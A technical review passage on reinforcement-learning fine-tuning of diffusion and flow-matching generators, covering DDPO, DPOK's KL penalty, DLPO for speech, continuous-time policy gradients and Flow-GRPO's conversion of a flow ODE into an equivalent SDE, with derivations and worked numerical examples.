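The gain from DDPO is more than three times as large as that from universal guidance, and far outside the standard errors. However, the comparison used only one prompt, because universal guidance took almost two minutes per image on an A100 GPU, against four seconds for ordinary sampling from the fine-tuned model. "Wolf" is also on the list of 45 animals used for the aesthetics task. The universal guidance settings were those its developers recommend for style transfer, so tuning them for this predictor might have increased its gain. DDPO needs extra computation only once, during training.

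### Prompt alignment and new prompts

Black and colleagues used a second neural network, the vision-language model LLaVA, to help compute a reward that nobody could write as a formula. LLaVA described each generated image in a sentence, and the reward was the description's similarity in meaning to the prompt, measured by BERTScore. The prompts combined the 45 animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. After fine-tuning, the images matched their prompts much better.

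The original model had never succeeded on some of these prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". A policy gradient can only reinforce what the sampler already produces occasionally, so the authors think that training on such a prompt alone would probably have failed. Progress had to carry over from easier prompts. Nearly all the images also became more like cartoons, though the reward did not explicitly call for this. The authors suggest that animals doing human tasks may appear mostly in cartoons in the original training data, or that LLaVA may recognise simple drawings more easily, but they tested neither explanation.

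Fine-tuning also improved results on prompts outside the training set. The aesthetic rating rose almost as much for 38 animals left out of training as for the training animals, and it rose less for 50 everyday objects such as toasters and chairs. The model trained for prompt alignment could also draw animals taking an exam, an activity that was not in its training prompts.

### When the reward goes up and the images get worse

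Training the model to produce images with large file sizes eventually reduced its output to noise. On prompts that named a number of animals, the model learned to exploit LLaVA by writing the number in the image, as with "sixx ttutttas" above a group of eight turtles. The concurrent method DPOK penalised distance from the original model, but Black and colleagues used no such penalty. They picked the last good checkpoint by eye for their sample images.

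Oertell, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran into related trouble in *RL for Consistency Models* when they ran the original DDPO code with its default settings on Dreamshaper v7, a descendant of Stable Diffusion. After 72 hours the aesthetic rating had reached about 9.5, on a scale whose training data stop at 10, and then the rating crashed. They saw the same crash on the alignment task. They suspected the fixed learning rate but did not try a decaying one. Their own method applied the same kind of policy gradient to consistency models, which need far fewer steps to make an image. With eight steps per image, it trained up to 17 times faster than DDPO on the aesthetics task, which suggests that much of DDPO's training time comes from its long trajectories.

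In *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024) fine-tuned a model of celebrity faces with DDPO and compared 1,000 of its samples with 1,000 from the original model, using the same random seeds. The mean aesthetic rating rose from 5.11 to 5.58, but the faces became more alike. In a two-dimensional map of image features, the fine-tuned samples clustered around the original model's highest-rated face. Distances in such a map are only approximate, but the DDPO objective gives good reason to expect this result. DDPO maximises the average reward over samples, and a model can do that by producing its single highest-reward image every time.

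## 2023 to early 2025: DPOK's KL penalty and the continuous-time view

A reward model trained on human judgements is only approximately right, and a policy gradient will exploit its errors if training goes on long enough. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent this in *DPOK* (diffusion policy optimization with KL regularization) by penalising the diffusion model for moving away from its pretrained version. They arrived at the same denoising MDP as Black and colleagues, who were working at the same time.

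For language models, the usual KL penalty covers the whole sequence of tokens, because the sequence is the output. The latents of a denoising trajectory are not part of the output, so Fan and colleagues wanted to penalise only a change in the finished images:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}}(x_0\mid c)\big).$$

Both densities are the intractable integrals that DDPO avoids, so DPOK replaces this penalty with an upper bound.

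### The lemma

Suppose that the fine-tuned and the pretrained sampler are both Markov chains and start from the same Gaussian noise. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}}(x_0\mid c)\big)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{x_t\sim p_\theta}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\big)\Big].$$

The proof goes through the KL between whole trajectories. Leaving out the prompt, one can split that divergence into a part for the image and a part for the path that led to it:

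$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{0:T})\|p_{\text{pre}}(x_{0:T})\big)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_0)\|p_{\text{pre}}(x_0)\big)+\mathbb E_{x_0\sim p_\theta}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\|p_{\text{pre}}(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\big)\Big].$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so the image part is at most the total. (Fan and colleagues cite the data processing inequality for this step.) The total is easy to compute because each trajectory's density is a product. In the logarithm of the ratio, the two starting densities cancel and a sum over steps remains:

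$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T})}{p_{\text{pre}}(x_{0:T})}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{p_{\text{pre}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}.$$

Averaging each term over $x_{t-1}$ with $x_t$ held fixed gives a per-step KL, and averaging over $x_t$ completes the proof.

The bound exceeds the KL between the finished samples by the path part, which can be large. Suppose a one-dimensional sampler has two steps, each adding noise of standard deviation 0.5, and fine-tuning raises the mean of the first step by 0.1 and lowers the mean of the second by 0.1. The distribution of finished samples doesn't change, so its KL is 0, but the bound is $0.02+0.02=0.04$. The penalty therefore also discourages some changes that have no effect on the distribution of images.

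In return, every term has the closed form for two Gaussians of equal variance, a squared difference of means. The DDPM formula for the mean turns it into a squared difference of noise predictions:

$$\frac{\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{pre}}\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}=\frac{\beta_t^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\,\|\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon_{\text{pre}}\|^2.$$

Training runs a frozen copy of the pretrained network on the latents the sampler has already recorded and compares its output with that of the network being fine-tuned.

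### The algorithm and its learned baseline

DPOK starts from the pretrained weights and repeats two operations. It draws a batch of prompts and samples a full trajectory for each with the current model, and then it takes a descent step along

$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}\,\nabla_\theta D_t-\lambda_r\,r(x_0,c)\,\nabla_\theta\ell_t\big)\right],$$

where $\ell_t$ is the current model's log-probability of the recorded step from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$, and $D_t$ is the per-step KL from the lemma. This is not quite the gradient of the penalised objective. The bound averages over latents that the current model produces, so a change in the weights also changes which latents occur. The exact gradient has another term that makes each step answerable for the KL at all later steps. Fan and colleagues dropped it to save computation and found that training worked well without it.

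In the main experiments, each round sampled 10 trajectories and made five updates from them, using importance ratios and DDPO's clip range of $10^{-4}$. The run ended after 20,000 images and 10,000 updates. With $\lambda_r=10$ and $\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}=0.01$, one point of reward counts as much as 1,000 units of summed KL, at least in the formula as written.

Fan and colleagues also subtract a baseline from the reward. They train a second network $V(x_t,c)$ to predict the final reward from the current latent, and multiply each step's gradient by $r(x_0,c)-V(x_t,c)$. Unlike the running mean that DDPO subtracts for each prompt, this baseline can account for all the noise the sampler drew before step $t$. For the prompt "A dog on the moon", the learned baseline raised the final reward from 0.86 to 1.51.

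### What DPOK achieved

Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank additions to them. The reward was ImageReward, a model trained on human assessments of images and prompts. When they tested it on pairs of images that people had compared, ImageReward agreed with the human choice in 86% of pairs for prompts about colour, 74% for counting, and 65% for complex prompts from real users, where guessing would give 50%. Errors this frequent give a policy gradient many ways to raise the reward without producing images that people prefer.

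DPOK trained a separate model for each of four prompts, which tested colour (a green rabbit), composition (a cat and a dog), counting (four wolves in a park) and location (a dog on the moon). The baseline was supervised fine-tuning on 20,000 images from the original model, weighted by reward as in earlier work by Lee and colleagues, also with a KL penalty. Both methods raised ImageReward on all four prompts, and DPOK raised it more. Supervised fine-tuning often produced over-saturated colours, and it scored lower on aesthetics than DPOK and sometimes lower than the original model. Eight people compared sets of four images from the two methods, using 160 images per model, and on average they preferred DPOK's for both prompt alignment and quality.

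Larger prompt sets brought smaller gains. Training on 104 captions from the MS-COCO image collection raised ImageReward from 0.22 to 0.55, and training on 183 prompts from the DrawBench test set raised it from 0.13 to 0.58. The aesthetic rating rose by 0.04 in each case. These runs used 50,000 images, the learned baseline, and a KL weight ten times smaller. Fan and colleagues evaluated the models on the training prompts. A separate run used the prompt "Four roses", which is also a brand of whiskey. The original model tended to draw whiskey; after fine-tuning, it drew flowers, and ImageReward rose from −0.52 to 1.12.

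The evidence for the penalty is thin. Fan and colleagues compared training with and without it on one prompt, the green rabbit. With the penalty, the model reached high ImageReward and aesthetic scores together. Without it, some images had over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes. They varied the penalty's weight only in supervised fine-tuning, from 0.1 to 5, and not in the reinforcement learning runs. In supervised fine-tuning, the more effective of two penalties improved image quality but clearly lowered reward. They attribute the difference between the two methods to where each applies the penalty. Supervised fine-tuning compares the two networks only on a fixed set of old images, while DPOK compares them on what the current model has just produced.

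### DDPO without a penalty

Black and colleagues doubted that a penalty was necessary. They cited 2022 findings by Leo Gao and colleagues, which suggest that KL regularisation may do no more than early stopping. In an appendix, they compared DDPO with DPOK on DPOK's four prompts, using the same base model, LoRA and ImageReward, but training one model for all four prompts and omitting the KL term. They report that DDPO outperformed DPOK in every comparison.

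This result is weak evidence about the penalty, because Black and colleagues did not run DPOK. They copied its scores from the DPOK paper, which reports them only after 20,000 images. The two setups also differed in many other ways. DDPO sampled 256 images per round instead of 10, normalised the rewards for each prompt, and used a learning rate of 0.0003, thirty times DPOK's. Black and colleagues had found that LoRA needs a higher learning rate, so DPOK may have trained too slowly. However, DDPO's 20,000 images seem to cover all four prompts together, whereas DPOK used 20,000 for each, which would make DDPO's lead more impressive.

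In DDPO's own curves, the aesthetic rating for the four wolves began to fall within 25,000 images. Black and colleagues took this as a sign of significant but not severe overoptimisation. With only a single point from DPOK, we cannot tell whether its penalty would have prevented the fall.

### KL in the loss or in the reward

DPOK puts the penalty in the loss and differentiates its closed form. Many language-model methods instead subtract the log-ratio of the two models from the reward and leave the rest to the policy gradient. For the KL between whole trajectories $\tau$, this is exact:

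$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{p_{\text{pre}}(\tau)}\right]=\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{p_{\text{pre}}(\tau)}\;\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)\right].$$

(Differentiating the logarithm itself adds $\mathbb E[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)]$, which is zero.) The reward version thus includes the term that DPOK drops, but it estimates the gradient from random draws. Take a single step with standard deviation 0.5, a fine-tuned mean of 0.1 and a pretrained mean of 0. The derivative of the KL with respect to the mean is $0.1/0.25=0.4$, and the loss version returns exactly this number every time. With $x=\mu+\sigma z$, one draw in the reward version returns

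$$\left(\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{\mu z}{\sigma}\right)\frac{z}{\sigma},$$

which also averages 0.4 but has a standard deviation of 0.57.

Chen, Byun and colleagues (2024), in *DLPO*, compared the two versions on speech. They fine-tuned WaveGrad 2, a diffusion model that turns text into raw audio waveforms, with ten denoising steps. The reward was UTMOS, a network that predicts how listeners would rate a recording from 1 to 5. A second predictor, NISQA, served as a check against overfitting to the first, and a speech recogniser counted misheard words. Their own method, DLPO, also puts a penalty in the reward, but the penalty is the model's ordinary denoising loss. The scores on 200 new texts were:

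| Method | UTMOS (the reward) | NISQA | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.90 | 3.74 | 1.5 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 2.18 | 3.00 | 8.9 |
| DDPO, no penalty | 2.69 | 2.96 | 2.1 |
| KL in the reward | 3.02 | 3.73 | 1.3 |
| KL in the loss (DPOK) | 3.18 | 3.76 | 1.1 |
| Denoising loss only, no UTMOS | 3.16 | 3.45 | 1.4 |
| DLPO | 3.65 | 4.02 | 1.2 |
| Human speech | 4.20 | 4.37 | – |

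Having a KL penalty at all made the clearest difference. DDPO, which has none, ended below the original model even on the reward it was meant to raise, and its audio became noisy, whereas both KL versions improved on the original's UTMOS. DPOK scored only slightly higher than the version with KL in the reward. During training, that version climbed to about 3.5 and then declined, while DPOK stayed near that level, which would fit a noisier gradient when KL is in the reward. But the paper's pseudocode for the two methods is almost identical and refers to the same equation, so it is unclear how much the implementations differed. Training on the denoising loss alone, with no reward for speech quality, also matched DPOK's UTMOS, so DPOK's score is weak evidence that the model learned from the reward.

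### When the step size goes to zero

DDPO and DPOK both fix the number of denoising steps before training. In *Score as Action*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected that the model adapts to that number. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on one prompt using DDPO with 50 steps. ImageReward rose by 0.046 when they sampled with 50 steps, but by less than 0.016 with 100.

Their remedy was to define the decision problem in continuous time, a theory that Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scores as Actions*, had set out the previous September. One small step of the reverse SDE is

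$$x_{t-h}=x_t-h\big[f(x_t,t)-g(t)^2a_t\big]+g(t)\sqrt h\;\epsilon,$$

where an ordinary sampler sets $a_t$ to the network's estimate of the score. As $h$ shrinks, the next latent merges with the current one, so "choose the next latent" no longer describes a decision. The score estimate $a_t$ does not shrink, and it is the only part of the step that the network controls. It becomes the action.

In DDPO the sampler's noise is part of the policy, but here it is part of the environment, so the policy needs randomness of its own. Zhao and colleagues draw the action from a Gaussian around the network's output, $a_t\sim\mathcal N(\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c),\Sigma_t)$. Drawing a fresh action at each step adds a variance of $h^2g^4\Sigma_t$ per step. There are about $1/h$ steps per unit of time, so the total added variance is proportional to $h$ and vanishes as $h\to0$, while the total variance from the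 sampler's own noise stays fixed.

DPOK's penalty does have a finite limit. If the two networks' scores differ by $\Delta_t=\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{pre}}$, the means of one step differ by $hg^2\Delta_t$ and the variance is $g^2h$, so

$$\frac{\|hg^2\Delta_t\|^2}{2g^2h}=\frac h2\,g^2\|\Delta_t\|^2,\qquad\text{and the sum tends to}\qquad\mathbb E\int_0^T\frac{g(t)^2}{2}\,\|\Delta_t\|^2\,\mathrm dt.$$

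With $g=1$ and a constant difference of 0.2 over one unit of time, the penalty is 0.02 whether the sampler takes 50 steps or 100. Zhao and colleagues subtract this integral from the reward as a running cost. Gao, Zha and Zhou (2024), in *Reward-Directed Score-Based Diffusion Models via q-Learning*, correctly give the integral as the KL between whole paths. This makes it an upper bound on the KL between the distributions of finished images, since differences along the path can cancel, as in the two-step example above. Zhao and colleagues state as a theorem that the integral equals the KL between the distributions of finished images, which cannot hold in general.

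The policy gradient becomes an integral too:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\left[\int_0^T\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid x_t,c)\;q(t,x_t,a_t)\,\mathrm dt\right].$$

Here $q$ is an advantage per unit of time, meaning the rate at which the expected outcome changes if the sampler takes action $a_t$ for an instant and then returns to its policy. The only term in $q$ that depends on the action is $g^2\,a_t\cdot\nabla_xV$, where $V(t,x)$ is the expected final reward minus any remaining running cost. An action is therefore good if it pushes the latent towards higher $V$. The action noise has almost no effect on the finished image, so the learning signal has to come through $V$, and the method depends on a well-trained value network.

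Zhao and colleagues built their value function by applying the reward model to the estimated clean image $\hat x_0$ and adding a learned correction. The correction is needed because $\hat x_0$ is an average of possible final images, and its reward generally differs from their average reward. Scoring $\hat x_0$ instead of the noisy latent cut the squared prediction error from 2.63 to 0.67, and a better weighting of the two terms cut it to 0.29.

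Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward and sampled with 25, 50 and 100 steps. After 20 epochs the three reward curves almost always overlapped, which supports the claim that the learned scores carry over to other step counts. At 50 steps, the reward also rose faster and more steadily than with discrete-time training, but the new method also had a value network, so the continuous-time formulation may not be the only reason for the faster learning. Training still needs a time grid to estimate the integral, but the definition of the policy no longer depends on the grid, so the sampler's single steps don't need a simple Gaussian density. They note that with a higher-order solver such as Heun's method, discrete-time reinforcement learning would have to solve a high-dimensional root-finding problem at every step.

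Gao and colleagues used the same action for a different purpose, to train a model on a reward without any pretrained model. Their running cost measures the distance from the true score of the data, which they estimate roughly from training examples as they go (in an image task, one example per estimate was enough). They also add a bonus for randomness, with a temperature $\kappa$. The best policy is then proportional to the exponential of a quadratic in $a$, and completing the square gives

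$$\pi^*(a\mid t,x)=\mathcal N\!\left(\nabla_x\log p_t(x)+\tfrac12\nabla_xJ^*(t,x),\;\frac{\kappa}{2g(t)^2}\,I\right),$$

where $J^*$ is the best achievable value from that latent. The ideal action is the true score plus a push towards higher reward. In their tests on two-dimensional data, DDPO drifted too far from the data, and DPOK did about as well as their method when the pretrained model was good but much worse when it was poor.

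Because exploration comes from randomness in the action, the sampler no longer has to be random. Gao and colleagues extended their method to the probability flow ODE and to DDIM, found that the best policy is still Gaussian, and reported faster training than with the SDE.

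## May 2025: converting a deterministic flow sampler into a stochastic one

Gao and colleagues could train a deterministic sampler because they put the randomness into the action and learned to estimate each action's value. DDPO works without a value estimate, but it needs a probability density for every step. Newer image and video generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and HunyuanVideo are flow-matching models, and people normally sample from them by solving the flow ODE, which is deterministic and so gives no such density.

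*Flow-GRPO* (Liu et al.) and *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu et al.), both published in May 2025, replace the ODE with an SDE that has the same marginals, so that each step is again a draw from a Gaussian.

### Why the DDPO recipe fails on an ODE

An Euler step maps $x_t$ deterministically to $x_t-h\,v_\theta(x_t,t)$, so as a policy it puts all its probability on a single latent. This distribution has no density, so $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-h}\mid x_t)$, which DDPO multiplies by the reward, does not exist.

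The importance ratio also fails. Suppose the latent is 1, the step size is 0.1 and the old model's velocity is −0.42, so the sampler records a next latent of 1.042. An update then changes the velocity to −0.43. The new model always produces 1.043, so its probability of producing 1.042 is zero. The ratio is therefore 1 if the velocity is unchanged and 0 after any change, however small, so gradient ascent has no usable gradient. *CrystalGRPO* (2026), which applies Flow-GRPO to crystal structure prediction, abandons the ODE both because it lacks stepwise probabilities and because GRPO needs distinct trajectories to compare.

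An ODE sampler does have one source of randomness, the starting noise $x_1$, and different seeds give different images with different rewards. But the log-probability of such a trajectory consists of the single term $\log\mathcal N(x_1;0,I)$, which does not contain $\theta$, so REINFORCE returns a gradient of zero. The expected reward still depends on the weights, through the map $F_\theta$ from starting noise to finished image:

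$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E_{x_1}\big[r(F_\theta(x_1))\big],\qquad \nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E_{x_1}\left[\left(\frac{\partial F_\theta}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla r(F_\theta(x_1))\right].$$

This gradient contains $\nabla r$, the derivative of the reward with respect to the image, which an object counter cannot provide. If one seed gives three dogs and another gives the requested four, the rewards show which seed did better, but not how to change the weights so that more seeds give four.

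One could also treat the whole image as a single action, as reward-weighted regression does, because the finished sample of an ODE has a computable density. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* mentions the tool for this, the instantaneous change of variables. Along a solution of the ODE, the log-density changes at the rate $-\nabla\cdot v$, where the divergence $\nabla\cdot v$ measures how fast nearby latents move apart. Integrating from noise to data gives

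$$\log p_\theta(x_0)=\log\mathcal N(x_1;0,I)+\int_0^1\nabla\cdot v_\theta(x_t,t)\,\mathrm dt.$$

In one dimension with $v=0.5x$, for example, the sampler multiplies all distances by $e^{-0.5}\approx0.61$ and the density by $e^{0.5}\approx1.65$.

The divergence takes a lot of computation because it is a sum of one derivative per coordinate. An exact value for a latent with 10,000 coordinates requires 10,000 backward passes through the network at every step. A random projection gives an unbiased but noisy estimate from a single pass. The policy gradient would still have to differentiate the entire integral with respect to $\theta$, including the path, because changing the velocity field changes the path to the same image. That would lose DDPO's main convenience, which is backpropagating through only one network evaluation at a time.

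Liu and colleagues consider the cost of the divergence less important than the lack of exploration.

### Finding an SDE with the same marginals

Flow-GRPO adds Gaussian noise to every Euler step to get a density, and it also changes the drift, which it derives by requiring that the marginals stay the same. Noise alone would be simpler and would also give a density, but it would spread the latents out, and the network would then receive noisier inputs than it saw at the same $t$ in training. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026), a survey of work that followed Flow-GRPO, omits the drift change and gives the method as $\mathrm dx=v\,\mathrm dt+\sigma\,\mathrm dw$.

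Let $p_t$ be the density of latents that follow the ODE. The ODE moves probability around without creating or destroying any, so the density at a point changes only by what flows in and out. This is the *continuity equation*:

$$\partial_t p_t=-\nabla\cdot(v\,p_t).$$

For an SDE $\mathrm dx=f\,\mathrm dt+\sigma_t\,\mathrm dw$ with a drift $f$ still to be found, the corresponding law is the *Fokker–Planck equation*:

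$$\partial_t p_t=-\nabla\cdot(f\,p_t)+\tfrac12\sigma_t^2\,\nabla^2p_t.$$

The additional term is the one that describes the spread of heat. Since $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$, it equals $\nabla\cdot\big(\tfrac12\sigma_t^2\,p_t\nabla\log p_t\big)$, and it can move inside the first term:

$$\partial_t p_t=-\nabla\cdot\Big[\big(f-\tfrac12\sigma_t^2\nabla\log p_t\big)\,p_t\Big].$$

Noise therefore has the same effect on the density as an extra velocity $-\tfrac12\sigma_t^2\nabla\log p_t$, which points away from regions where latents are common. The SDE matches the ODE if the expression in round brackets equals $v$, which requires

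$$f=v+\tfrac12\sigma_t^2\,\nabla\log p_t.$$

Other drifts would also work, because different flows can produce the same change in density, but this is the natural choice. *Chamaileon* (2026), a paper on protein binder design, reaches the same result more directly by treating the flow ODE as the probability flow ODE of an unknown SDE and solving for that SDE's drift.

This conversion was known before 2025. *Stochastic Interpolants* (2023), by Albergo, Boffi and Vanden-Eijnden, describes a sampler whose drift is the ODE's velocity plus a multiple $\epsilon(t)$ of the score, and setting $\epsilon(t)=0$ recovers the ODE. Here that multiple is $\sigma_t^2/2$. *BayesFP* (2026), which credits the conversion to Singh and Fischer, points out that it works for any non-negative noise function. Each such choice of $\sigma_t$ therefore gives an SDE sampler for the same trained flow model.

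### Reversing time and removing the score

The SDE just found runs in the direction of increasing $t$, from data to noise, and a sampler needs the other direction. Liu and colleagues use a theorem that Anderson published in 1982: to reverse an SDE, subtract $\sigma_t^2\nabla\log p_t$ from its drift. That leaves $v+\tfrac12\sigma_t^2\nabla\log p_t-\sigma_t^2\nabla\log p_t$, so the sampler follows

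$$\mathrm dx=\Big[v-\tfrac12\sigma_t^2\,\nabla\log p_t\Big]\mathrm dt+\sigma_t\,\mathrm d\bar w.$$

The sign of the correction has flipped, but so has the sign of $\mathrm dt$, which is negative when $t$ runs from 1 to 0. In either direction, the correction pushes latents towards regions where they are common, counteracting the spreading.

The equation still contains the score, which a flow model doesn't output directly. As before, on the straight path the velocity determines it:

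$$\nabla\log p_t(x)=-\frac xt-\frac{1-t}{t}\,v(x,t).$$

Putting this into the reverse SDE produces Flow-GRPO's drift:

$$\mathrm dx=\Big[v+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x+(1-t)\,v\big)\Big]\mathrm dt+\sigma_t\,\mathrm d\bar w.$$

Everything in it is either the current latent, a known number or the output of the existing network, so the conversion needs no retraining.

### The update rule

One Euler–Maruyama step of size $h$ is

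$$x_{t-h}=\underbrace{x_t-h\,v_\theta}_{\text{ODE step}}\;-\;\frac{\sigma_t^2h}{2t}\,\underbrace{\big(x_t+(1-t)\,v_\theta\big)}_{\text{predicted noise }\hat x_1}\;+\;\sigma_t\sqrt h\;\epsilon,\qquad\epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

Flow-GRPO writes this rule for $x_{t+\Delta t}$, and several later papers copied that form. Taken literally, the rule requires $\Delta t$ to be negative in the drift and positive under the square root. *Neighbor GRPO* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2025) avoids this contradiction by using a positive step size, and groups the terms as above.

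The grouping shows what the extra terms do. The sampler takes its ordinary ODE step, removes some of the noise that the network believes is in the latent, and puts fresh noise in its place. To see that the amounts balance, set the ODE step aside and suppose that the network identifies the noise perfectly. The latent contains the noise vector with coefficient $t$, which means a noise variance of $t^2$. The removal lowers the coefficient to $t-\sigma_t^2h/2t$ and the variance to

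$$t^2-\sigma_t^2h+\frac{\sigma_t^4h^2}{4t^2}.$$

The fresh noise then adds back $\sigma_t^2h$, leaving a surplus of $\sigma_t^4h^2/4t^2$. This surplus is negligible when the steps are very small, but the short runs used for training take larger steps. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (2025) later showed that samples from these runs end up noisier than the schedule specifies.

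For the amount of noise, Liu and colleagues chose

$$\sigma_t=a\sqrt{\frac{t}{1-t}},$$

with $a=0.7$ in their main experiments. The noise is strong early in sampling and fades towards the end: $\sigma_t$ is 2.1 at $t=0.9$, 0.7 at $t=0.5$ and 0.23 at $t=0.1$. The formula is infinite at $t=1$, where sampling begins, so an implementation has to substitute a finite value for the first step. With this schedule the factor $\sigma_t^2/2t$ simplifies to $a^2/(2(1-t))$, and the division by $t$, which could cause trouble near the end of sampling, disappears.

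Setting $a=0$ gives back the ODE. Larger values bring more exploration but also noisier trajectories, as *VGGRPO* (2026), on video generation, notes.

### A check with Gaussian data

Let the data $x_0$ and the noise $x_1$ be independent standard normal numbers. The latent $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\,x_1$ then has variance $(1-t)^2+t^2$, which is 0.5 at $t=0.5$. There, $x_t$ is the average of $x_0$ and $x_1$, which doesn't indicate which of the two is larger, so the expected value of $x_1-x_0$ given $x_t$ is zero. The velocity equals this expected value, so an ODE step from $t=0.5$ leaves every latent unchanged.

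With $a=0.7$, $\sigma_t$ is also 0.7 at this point, and the predicted noise is $x_t$ itself. The SDE step becomes

$$x_{t-h}=(1-0.49h)\,x_t+0.7\sqrt h\;\epsilon.$$

The new variance is

$$0.5\,(1-0.49h)^2+0.49h=0.5-0.49h+0.12h^2+0.49h=0.5+0.12h^2.$$

The extra drift removes variance at a rate of 0.49 per unit of time, and the fresh noise adds it back at the same rate. Each latent moves, but to first order in $h$ the distribution stays the same, as it does under the ODE. Without the drift correction, a step of $h=0.1$ would raise the variance from 0.5 to 0.549. Smaller steps would not help, because the excess per unit of time would stay the same.

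### The Gaussian policy and its KL penalty

Given $x_t$, the only random quantity in the update is $\epsilon$, so the next latent is a Gaussian with the same variance $\sigma_t^2h$ in every direction. Collecting terms gives its mean:

$$\mu_\theta(x_t,t)=\Big(1-\frac{\sigma_t^2h}{2t}\Big)x_t-h\,k_t\,v_\theta(x_t,t),\qquad k_t=1+\frac{\sigma_t^2(1-t)}{2t}.$$

In $D$ dimensions, the log-probability of a recorded step is

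$$\log\pi_\theta(x_{t-h}\mid x_t,c)=-\frac{\|x_{t-h}-\mu_\theta\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2h}-\frac D2\log(2\pi\sigma_t^2h).$$

The last term does not depend on $\theta$ and cancels in the importance ratio. *SimWAM* (2026), which trains a driving model this way, also notes that the mean returns to the plain ODE step as the noise vanishes. Since the weights enter only through the velocity, the gradient is short:

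$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta=-\frac{k_t\sqrt h}{\sigma_t}\left(\frac{\partial v_\theta}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\epsilon.$$

Under Flow-GRPO's schedule, $k_t$ equals $1+a^2/2$ at every $t$, which is 1.245 for $a=0.7$. A change in the velocity therefore moves the mean of an SDE step about a quarter further than it would move an ODE step, because the velocity also affects the noise prediction.

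In the Gaussian example, a latent of 1 at $t=0.5$ with $h=0.1$ gives a next latent with mean 0.951 and standard deviation 0.221. If the sampler draws $\epsilon=0.8$, the next latent is 1.128. The gradient of its log-probability with respect to the velocity is $-1.245\times0.316\times0.8/0.7=-0.45$. If the finished sample gets a good reward, the update therefore lowers the velocity, which raises the mean towards 1.128. Changing the velocity from 0 to −0.1 moves the mean to 0.963 and gives an importance ratio of 1.044. With the ODE sampler, the same change would have dropped the ratio from 1 to 0.

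The KL penalty follows just as directly. The fine-tuned and the reference model have the same variance at each step, and their means differ by $h\,k_t(v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}})$. The formula for two Gaussians gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac{\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2h}=\frac h2\left(\frac{\sigma_t(1-t)}{2t}+\frac1{\sigma_t}\right)^{\!2}\|v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}\|^2.$$

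For the velocity change of 0.1 in the example, this is 0.0016. As in DPOK, the penalty requires one extra evaluation of a frozen network per step, and the sum over steps bounds the KL between the finished samples of the two SDE samplers.

The noise schedule also determines how the penalty treats different times. Substituting $\sigma_t=a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ turns the formula into

$$\frac h2\cdot\frac{1-t}{t}\left(\frac1a+\frac a2\right)^{\!2}\|v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}\|^2.$$

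The factor $(1-t)/t$ is 1/9 at $t=0.9$ and 9 at $t=0.1$. The penalty for the same change in velocity is therefore 81 times as large near the end of sampling as near the start, so it constrains the early, high-noise steps much less. The factor in $a$ is smallest at $a=\sqrt2$. Below that value, reducing the noise increases the penalty for any given change. Lowering $a$ from 0.7 to 0.1 multiplies the penalty by about 32.

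### When the two samplers really agree

The derivation guarantees equal marginals only if the network supplies the exact score and the steps are infinitely small, and neither condition holds in practice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds that score error and discretization error affect stochastic and deterministic samplers differently.

Finite steps introduce error in both samplers. In the Gaussian example, the true variance at $t=0.4$ is $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$, but a step of 0.1 from $t=0.5$ gives a variance of 0.5 with the ODE sampler and 0.5012 with the SDE sampler. The error per step scales as $h^2$ and the number of steps as $1/h$, so the total error goes to zero as the step size $h$ shrinks.

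Liu and colleagues compared the samplers on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before any fine-tuning. With 40 steps, they could not tell ODE images from SDE images by eye. With 10 steps, the number they use in training, the SDE images had visible colour drift and blurred details, and with 5 steps they also had artefacts. A visual comparison of a few examples could miss subtle differences at 40 steps, but it makes a large error in the conversion unlikely.

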